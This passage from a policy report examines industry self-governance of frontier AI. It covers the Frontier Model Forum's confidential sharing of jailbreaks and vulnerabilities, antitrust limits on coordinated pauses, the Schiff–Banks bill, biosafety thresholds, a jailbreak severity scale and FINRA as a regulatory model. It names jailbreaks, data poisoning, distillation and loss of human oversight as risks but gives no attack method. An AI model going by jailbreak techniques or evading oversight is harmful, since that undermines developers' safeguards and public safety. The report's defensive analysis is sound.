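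Repeat checks and accuracy bonuses require something definite to measure. Two teams can sample the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit. They can also each run the virology test on the same model, but they may disagree about whether the score makes the model dangerous. Paying evaluators for accuracy would work only for the score.

An industry body could not copy Gujarat's regulator, which could close a plant, or cut off its water and electricity, for failing to submit an audit or for breaking its pollution limits. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. An FMF member that disliked an evaluator's findings could ignore them or leave. A government could supply the penalties, as Illinois will when its audit requirement begins in 2028. But Illinois leaves large developers to hire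 their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

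## Sharing safety information between rivals, and what antitrust law allows

A flaw in one company's model can also affect its competitors' models, so the company that finds it first can help the others. Publishing the details would also help attackers, so the FMF has set up a confidential channel for its members to exchange safety information. Competitors who cooperate can break US antitrust law, and in 2026 some leading developers asked for protection from it.

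### The 2025 agreement

All six FMF members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. They had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections with the FMF, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that let someone make a model misbehave. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the material a model learns from.
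- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

Before the agreement, the FMF made sure that researchers at the other companies knew when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models. The agreement goes further by letting members share material that they would not publish.

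The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the material, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a competitor's jailbreaks to test its own model or to generate training data that teaches the model to resist them, but it may not use what it learns about a competitor's model to plan a better product. This restriction could be hard to enforce inside a company where the same engineers work on safety and capabilities, and the Forum has not said publicly who checks compliance or what happens to a member that breaks the rule.

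The FMF has also not published the agreement itself. Outsiders know that sharing is voluntary, but not whether members who take part have accepted any deadlines or other duties. It makes sense to keep the shared material secret, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals, but that reason hardly applies to the rules for sharing it.

### What members have shared

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF has also used this shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

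The update gives no figures for how many items members shared, which companies contributed or how quickly anyone fixed a flaw. In May the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any. The Forum could safely publish an annual count of shared flaws and the typical time taken to fix them. These figures would be of little use to an attacker and would show outsiders how much members use the channel.

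The FMF planned to try sharing with non-members next, starting with other frontier developers, and to open more channels with governments. It also wanted to distribute safety tools too sensitive to release publicly. In May it was still working on the expansion. Until the channel includes non-members, a warning sent through it does not reach xAI, Mistral or any other developer outside the FMF.

### The distillation case

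The best-known use of the channel became public through the press. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation.

Companies can detect distillation more easily if they share information, because each may see only part of a campaign. A foreign developer can spread its prompts over thousands of accounts at several American companies, so that no single account looks unusual. If one company identifies a suspicious group of accounts, the others can search their own records for the same signs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so companies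 can check whether they received the same prompt without revealing its text.

The companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. Each had spent heavily on models that competitors outside the group could partly copy at a fraction of the cost. They mostly needed to exchange information about suspicious customers rather than their own mistakes. Chinese state media saw the effort as a sign of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

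There is also a real security argument. Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told Congress in June that distillation copies a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Foreign governments could then use the copy for cyber attacks. If the developer releases the copy as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, criminals can use it too, and no company can monitor them or cut off their access. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he also testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller narrowing in cyber capabilities, estimating that the gap between closed and open-weight models fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of distillation from that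 of the foreign developers' own research.

The case is good evidence that rivals will share information when sharing serves both safety and profit, but little evidence of what they do when the two conflict. Suppose a company discovers, a week before a launch, that its new model gives useful help with a biological weapon. Telling its competitors would reveal its plans and might bring pressure to delay. The agreement allows the company to share this discovery, but outsiders cannot know whether any member has ever shared one like it.

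### Sharing, reporting and responding

The FMF distinguishes information sharing from two other activities that people often confuse with it. The table is based on its May 2026 brief.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as a developer identifies an incident |
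| Who informs whom | Developers, researchers and governments inform one another | Usually a company informs an authority | The developer's own team leads and calls in others as needed |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let the authority oversee what is happening | To contain the damage and recover |

Companies can use a voluntary channel to share safety information and prepare to respond to incidents, for instance by putting their security teams in touch. But the channel cannot guarantee that the public or a regulator hears about an accident, because reporting is voluntary and the companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the most reason to stay silent. The channel also has limited reach. In the Hugging Face break-in, a warning through the FMF's channel would have reached OpenAI's five fellow members, but neither Hugging Face nor the EU.

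The Frontier Model Forum recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme not trigger a legal duty to report. It also thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other minor events. The reasoning is sensible, since a company that risks a penalty whenever it warns its competitors will warn them less often. But a series of near misses can be the best sign that a serious accident is coming, and a regulator might never see it under this arrangement. The public would then depend on the six companies to recognise the pattern and act on it.

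### How American antitrust law treats agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts don't judge all agreements the same way. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the two main approaches.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning they condemn them without considering any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit how much they produce, which are so likely to harm customers that judging each one separately isn't worth the effort. Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Five bakeries that agree to sell no more than 1,000 loaves a day each break the law whatever their motives, but if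 they share research on preventing oven fires, a court would examine the effect on competition before condemning it.

A safety motive may not help much even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not justify their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous in their profession.

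Courts treat private technical standards more leniently. About 600 private organisations set standards in the United States, for products ranging from building materials to medical devices. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, traces the history in his newsletter. The Supreme Court first approved standard-setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. It became very suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s, but now applies the rule of reason to genuine ones. According to Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, a challenger has to show that the group has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality.

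In *Eliason*, the leading decision, a court rejected a manufacturer's challenge to private standards for commercial refrigerators that its design had failed to meet. The standards gave manufacturers reasonable requirements in advance, and states could use them when writing their own safety rules. The court said that to win, the manufacturer would have to show either that the organisation had discriminated against it or that the whole arrangement was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

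Courts do step in when members abuse the process. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical pipe organised a block of votes within the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic pipe out of its widely used electrical code, regardless of the pipe's merits. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve, and the Supreme Court allowed antitrust liability.

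### Three kinds of safety cooperation

Sharing a vulnerability is the easiest case. A company that warns competitors about a jailbreak does not limit anyone's output or prices, so a court would very probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. The federal antitrust agencies took a similar view of ordinary cybersecurity in 2014, saying that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of threat information. A warning about a dangerous capability needs more care, because it may also reveal what an unreleased product can do and when it will be ready. The FMF's limits on how members use information should reduce this risk.

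Adopting a common test should also be lawful if the test is sound and the organisation applies it fairly. The FMF's members could all agree to run the Virology Capabilities Test and publish their scores. Hovenkamp also thinks that members of a standards organisation may agree not to deploy a product the organisation has identified as unsafe. Such a rule could keep a model off the market, so its design would matter. A danger threshold that applied equally to everyone would resemble the refrigerator standards in *Eliason*. If the largest companies chose an expensive test mainly because Cohere could not afford it, the steel-pipe case would be a closer comparison.

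An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk, since it limits what competitors produce. In the middle of 2026 Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead, who is a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined how a court might treat such an arrangement. He used a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which works as follows:

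1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. The other developers are told, and they stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and hardly any antitrust risk. If they sign a contract with one another, a court might condemn it outright. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend a third design, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor and the auditor triggers the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would keep a competitor's product off the market.

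A pause is more likely to last if the companies make firm promises, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but those same features would help a prosecutor prove that they had made an agreement. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it had caused, so a delay that cost customers $100 million could lead to a $300 million bill.

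AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported in September on a private suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies reached an agreement, since executives can express similar opinions in public without making one.

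### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to give AI companies some protection. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. One of them, Bob Latta, had drafted an amendment with a similar exemption in June, and the House Rules Committee (2026) published it. The sponsors emphasised the fight against Chinese distillation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) names the FMF as one of the bodies through which companies could cooperate, and lists Google and several AI safety groups as supporters.

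The text goes well beyond distillation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by a hostile state, where this seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
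- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that makes one of those outcomes substantially more likely;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a danger or benefits a hostile state.

Companies could share information and assistance on these risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. In both cases they would have to act exclusively for safety, though the bill's definition allows an "insubstantial" part of the action to serve another purpose. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they met this standard. Recipients of shared information would also need internal controls to prevent other uses of it.

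These conditions are demanding, but the bill has gaps. Companies would have to notify the department of a delay but would not have to wait for its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length. A clause ruling out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts applies expressly only to the exchange of information and assistance. A company that joined a delay partly to raise prices would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but a court would have to determine its motives. That could be difficult, because a delay that reduces a real danger can also protect the participants' profits.

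The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a pause by the most careful developers might let a careless one overtake them. The public would have little chance to raise this objection because the bill would require the government to keep the companies' notices secret. Some secrecy makes sense for a notice that describes how to misuse a model, but hiding even the existence and length of a pause would make it much harder for customers, smaller competitors and legislators to judge whether the companies were using their protection properly.

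The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists no hearings or amendments since. The annual defence bill was another possible route. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill earlier in the year.

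### The dispute over an exemption

The argument became much more prominent in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and for permission to coordinate it with competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help preserve its lead.

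Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had a similar suspicion. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies were "asking for barriers to entry" through regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, but his agency shares responsibility for enforcing antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

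The best evidence for antitrust protection concerns information sharing. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that FMF members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Company lawyers have to review contacts between researchers, and smaller firms may not have the staff for that. The antitrust agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, as the Mercatus Center noted in its response.

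In the Just Security article, people who helped shape the bill argue for it, relying partly on private remarks by company employees about what their lawyers fear. Those fears may be sincere, but they also suit a company that does not want to share. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, which supports the bill, said that once companies have legal protection "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The FMF's members signed an agreement and exchanged jailbreaks without an exemption, so the law has not prevented all useful sharing.

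Opponents of an exemption disagree about what should happen instead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, dismisses the companies' request as a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Hovenkamp prefers a well-designed standards organisation, possibly with government participation. He expects that companies left to agree on a pace of innovation would choose the most profitable one, which would almost certainly be much slower than the pace that is best for the public. He is also sceptical of leaving the job entirely to legislators, because he considers legislation too political and too slow to respond to change.

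In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One suggested the guidance could include prompt answers to companies' questions about specific plans, but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance because the major developers had shown they would not put safety first.

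Guidance would probably be enough for most exchanges about vulnerabilities, which already seem lawful. But it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and Congress still passed an exemption for sharing cyber security information in 2015, 20 months after the agencies' reassuring statement. A similar law for AI information sharing would carry modest risks. Agreements to delay products are far more open to abuse, and Congress could require advance approval and public notice for them without delaying protection for information sharing.

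An exemption would also only permit cooperation, so any company could still keep a flaw to itself or refuse to join a pause. Felstead suggests that the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models pass specified danger thresholds. Companies obeying a law are not conspiring with one another. He considers this the least likely option in the near term, but unlike an exemption, it would bind developers that did not want to stop.

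## How shared safety practices are written

Companies that want to warn each other about a dangerous model, or agree to delay one, first need to agree on what counts as dangerous. Much of the FMF's published work is guidance on questions like this. Members don't have to follow it, but it can still have consequences because legislators have borrowed from the company practices it describes.

### From working group to technical report

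According to its 2024–25 annual report, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) held "bi-monthly" meetings of a working group of biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies. These discussions fed into three issue briefs, which are short papers that define terms and record areas of agreement. On frontier AI frameworks, the FMF followed four briefs with four longer technical reports on how to put the frameworks into practice. The FMF's *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that experts also review the forum's cyber papers before release because a careless publication could help attackers.

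The guidance on thresholds went through all these stages. In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on the components of a safety framework. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) followed in February, then a brief on biological thresholds in May and a technical report in June.

It is much harder to find out which companies adopted the FMF's advice, since the FMF lists no follow-up study. Even a close match between a company's policy and a brief would be weak evidence that the company had followed the advice, because the briefs largely describe what members already do.

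The table sorts the Frontier Model Forum's 24 papers, published from October 2023 to July 2026, by the main subject of their titles.

| Subject | Issue briefs | Technical reports | Research updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and testing in general | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Biology | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber attacks and security | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear security | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other subjects, such as measuring computing power | 3 | 0 | 0 |

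Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. The FMF has also sent the US government five comments on its plans and draft guidance, which is a more direct way to influence public rules.

### The biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that all six members had adopted slight variations on the same threshold. A model crosses it by "significantly enabling" people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, beyond what other available resources allow. The members mostly chose to measure what a model can do. The computing power used to train it is easier to measure but a poorer guide to danger, and the probability of an attack is too uncertain to estimate reliably.

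The FMF advises developers to base their decision on several kinds of evidence, and lists abilities to look for, such as expert-level scientific reasoning. It doesn't define "significant", so developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much help is too much. It also doesn't specify what they should compare the model with. The table shows the members' thresholds, as of May 2025, for helping people with little expertise.

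| Company | Who the model would help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift" | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
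| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Tools available now, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |

The baseline in the last column can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In an invented example, beginners complete 5% of a set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, 15% with today's tools and 20% with a new model. The model adds 15 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over today's. If a company considers 10 points significant, the model crosses the threshold only when compared with the 2021 tools.

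Comparing each model with the latest tools also lets risk build up unnoticed. If four models in a row each add 5 points, beginners go from 15% to 35% although no single model crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids the problem, but it could hold back a careful company while others release similar models with weaker safeguards. The FMF discussed both approaches but did not choose between them.

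A company can still release a model that crosses the biosafety threshold. The FMF recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether to do more assessments or add safeguards, since a would-be attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. Members then apply another threshold to decide whether the model is safe enough to release with safeguards. Their wording for this threshold is even looser. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harm, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. An outsider could not use any of these phrases to show that a company had released a model it should have held back.

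Three members also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors didn't match them. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to remain more protective than the competitor, and Anthropic also promised to advocate for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. An industry body could help with this competition problem by getting everyone to commit to the same safeguards at once. In the June report, the FMF suggested that developers could promise to be at least as strict as current practice across the industry and share enough information to make that possible. It offered this as "one approach" and did not announce that any member had agreed to it.

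### Rating jailbreaks

In November 2026 the FMF published the first version of its framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a model to repeat textbook material matters less than one that helps criminals attack a hospital, and without a common scale, companies may disagree about which jailbreaks to fix first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the system security teams use to score ordinary software flaws.

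The Frontier Model Forum scores a jailbreak in four categories:

- Capability gain: how much dangerous ability it unlocks.
- Capability scope: how wide a range of harmful tasks it makes possible.
- Ease of deployment: how readily someone who has it can use it.
- Ease of discovery: how readily someone could find it.

An assessor combines the four scores in what the FMF calls a "tiered assessment methodology". Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale in July, developed with outside partners. Assessors using that draft add up four scores to rate a jailbreak from informational to critical (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). These ratings can quickly go out of date, because a jailbreak that took an expert months to find becomes easy to discover once somebody posts it online.

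A shared scale could help outside researchers, who now have little leverage. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on Adam Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. He and his co-authors write that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. With a shared scale, a researcher could at least show how a company's assessment departed from its own industry's method. But the FMF announced no deadlines for fixing jailbreaks at any level, so a company could accept a high rating and still delay the fix.

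The FMF is taking public comments until 21 December and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, the scale would be useful for independent checks, as repeat measurements at the same chimney were in Gujarat.

### Why agreement tends to produce description

The FMF called its June 2025 report a "survey" of common practice, and the need for agreement helps to explain why. If six developers tested each new model for 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks respectively, all of them could approve a paper stating that developers test for between two and ten weeks. A four-week minimum would require two of them to test for longer, which would give both a reason to object. The longest minimum that all six would already meet is two weeks, so adopting it would not change how long any of them test.

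Companies sometimes have good reasons to follow different safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report on safeguards points out that suitable measures depend on how a developer releases its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and block requests, but one that lets people download the model has to rely on other measures.

The FMF's defenders can also argue that a young science has to describe practices before it prescribes them. The FMF wrote in its biosafety brief that the field was too new to know what combination of evidence should determine whether a model had crossed the threshold. The contrast between Claude's high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and the inconclusive laboratory trial supports this caution. A minimum standard based on the test score could have forced companies to spend heavily on guarding against a danger that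 the trial, though small, did not detect.

New subjects also keep appearing. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* set out "preliminary areas of concern" about AI agents that operate specialised biology software. It is too early to expect firm rules on that subject.

The argument is weaker for questions that research can't answer. Experiments may show how much a model helps a beginner, but somebody still has to decide how much help is acceptable. The FMF accepted this in its June report, writing that decisions about acceptable risk require "inclusive public discourse". Spending more years describing company practice won't settle that question, and a board made up only of company representatives is poorly suited to decide it for the public.

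Standard-setters can also base a minimum on existing practice instead of waiting for new science. In July 2026 FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The standard consists entirely of defences that developers already use in their products. Since at least one company already runs each defence, a competitor can hardly claim that it is impossible, though it may be costly or unsuitable for a different kind of model. FAR.AI could write such a standard because it didn't need every developer's consent, but without that consent it can't make them comply.

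### How company practice became law

A government can impose a minimum without unanimous agreement, and several have started from the companies' own documents. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier AI frameworks in late 2023. In October 2023, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced that companies had released their policies at the government's request. The government also published a paper recommending, among other things, that developers state in advance what level of dangerous capability would make them slow down or pause. It noted that several companies were already putting this into practice.

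In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR. The EU then included a chapter on safety and security in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework.

The voluntary and legal versions are similar enough that one document can serve both. METR (2025) wrote a template for company frameworks that draws first on the EU code and then on common elements of existing company policies. Comparing Anthropic's biological threshold with SB 53 shows what a legislature added and what it left unchanged.

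| | Anthropic's policy, as of May 2025 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm it concerns | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Catastrophic risk, meaning about fifty or more people killed or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| When a model is too capable | When it can "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background | The developer sets and publishes its own thresholds |
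| Comparison | What the same people could do with the online resources of 2023 | The developer chooses |
| Cost of breaking it | Bad publicity | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's SB 53 has a penalty and is more specific than Anthropic's threshold about the scale of harm, but less specific about the model. Since developers choose their own thresholds, a framework written under SB 53 could use the word "significantly" and leave it as vague as it was in the voluntary version.

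*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends this approach partly because AI changes quickly, a reason the AEI also gives. It argues that the state should let companies design their own practices, then verify the companies' claims and use the evidence to write better laws. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. If officials look to common industry practice, FMF reports could influence what they accept as adequate, even though the reports were not written as minimum standards.

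Lawmakers have also gone beyond the industry's consensus. In June 2025 the FMF identified three areas that belonged in a framework: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber attacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. Each of its members' frameworks covered at least two of these. By November 2025 METR's template had a fourth category, harmful manipulation. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code also require developers to plan for risks from using models internally before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The paper reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

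If law is based on company practice, standards could fall when companies relax together. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes federal legislation under which a regulator would set minimum standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower them. This would prevent backsliding, but it could also preserve a requirement that later turned out to be useless. Microsoft, a founder of the FMF, now supports a public role too. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for governments to build on industry's standards while "retaining authority over requirements".

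### Britain's attempt to write best practice with industry

The UK is trying a different approach, in which a public body helps to write the guidance but doesn't impose it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute plans to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

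The institute has tested frontier models for three years and doesn't depend on developers for its budget. It can also draw on work with other governments. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on evaluating AI in July. The institute can publish advice that a developer dislikes, whereas the FMF would have to do so over the objections of a member that funds it and sits on its board.

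But the institute also depends on developers for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand this access and relies on the companies' goodwill. A company that objected to a proposed standard could cooperate less with testing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists statutory powers over model access and independent verification of companies' safety claims among the gaps in British policy. With a right to test models, the institute could write stricter guidance without risking the access it needs to check whether developers follow it.

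## Plans for a self-regulatory authority on the model of FINRA

Neither the FMF nor Britain's AI Security Institute can force a developer to open its models to inspection or stop it from releasing one. FINRA has powers like these over American brokers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI under federal oversight. By September, according to press reports, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without that oversight.

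### How FINRA works

FINRA's power starts with a legal requirement that nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public belong to it. A brokerage that dislikes the rules can't resign and keep trading, whereas a developer that left the FMF could keep selling its models.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but once its board approves a proposal, FINRA must file it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to let it stand. Even routine proposals go through this process, such as one listed in FINRA's *Board of Governors December Meeting* (2025) to let brokerages send customers information electronically unless they prefer paper.

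FINRA also inspects its members, investigates suspected violations and brings disciplinary cases. Penalties range from fines to suspension and expulsion. FINRA keeps money from fines separate from its operating budget and restricts its use, so it has less reason to fine members to fund itself. A firm that contests a penalty can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

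FINRA can put a brokerage out of business by expelling it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the case as part of a long shift from private to public control. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves, and William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power over many more of the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions.

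A regulator with the power to punish may not use it. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, considers its fines too low. Bennett said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors, but it labelled no firms in the first year it had this power. SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

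### How dealers captured FINRA's predecessor

Until 2007 FINRA was called the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In the 1990s it owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. On 8 August 1996 the SEC (1996) announced that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal securities law.

Part of the case concerned how Nasdaq's market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy or sell a stock, set prices. They profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices. At the time they quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many stocks they avoided the odd eighths, which kept the gap at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 to a 25-cent gap, compared with $125 if competition had cut the gap to one eighth.

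The SEC called this convention anticompetitive and found that the NASD had known about it since 1990 but never properly investigated it. The NASD was also lax in applying other rules to market makers, and sometimes used improvised standards that weren't in its rulebook. The SEC attributed this partly to the market makers' "undue influence".

The NASD accepted a formal censure without admitting or denying the findings. It also had to give 14 undertakings, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). One required it to give the public and others from outside the industry substantial representation in its governance. Another protected an internal audit team, which would report to a committee with a non-industry majority. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* reported that the NASD said it had already made changes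 that dealt with the problems.

Public supervision didn't prevent the capture, even though the SEC had held its stronger powers for two decades. But it did allow the SEC to uncover the problem and impose a remedy. The SEC investigated for more than eighteen months, reviewing thousands of hours of taped conversations and taking testimony from dozens of people. An AI industry body that reported to no public agency would have no supervisor able to demand its files, although a court might obtain some of them in a lawsuit.

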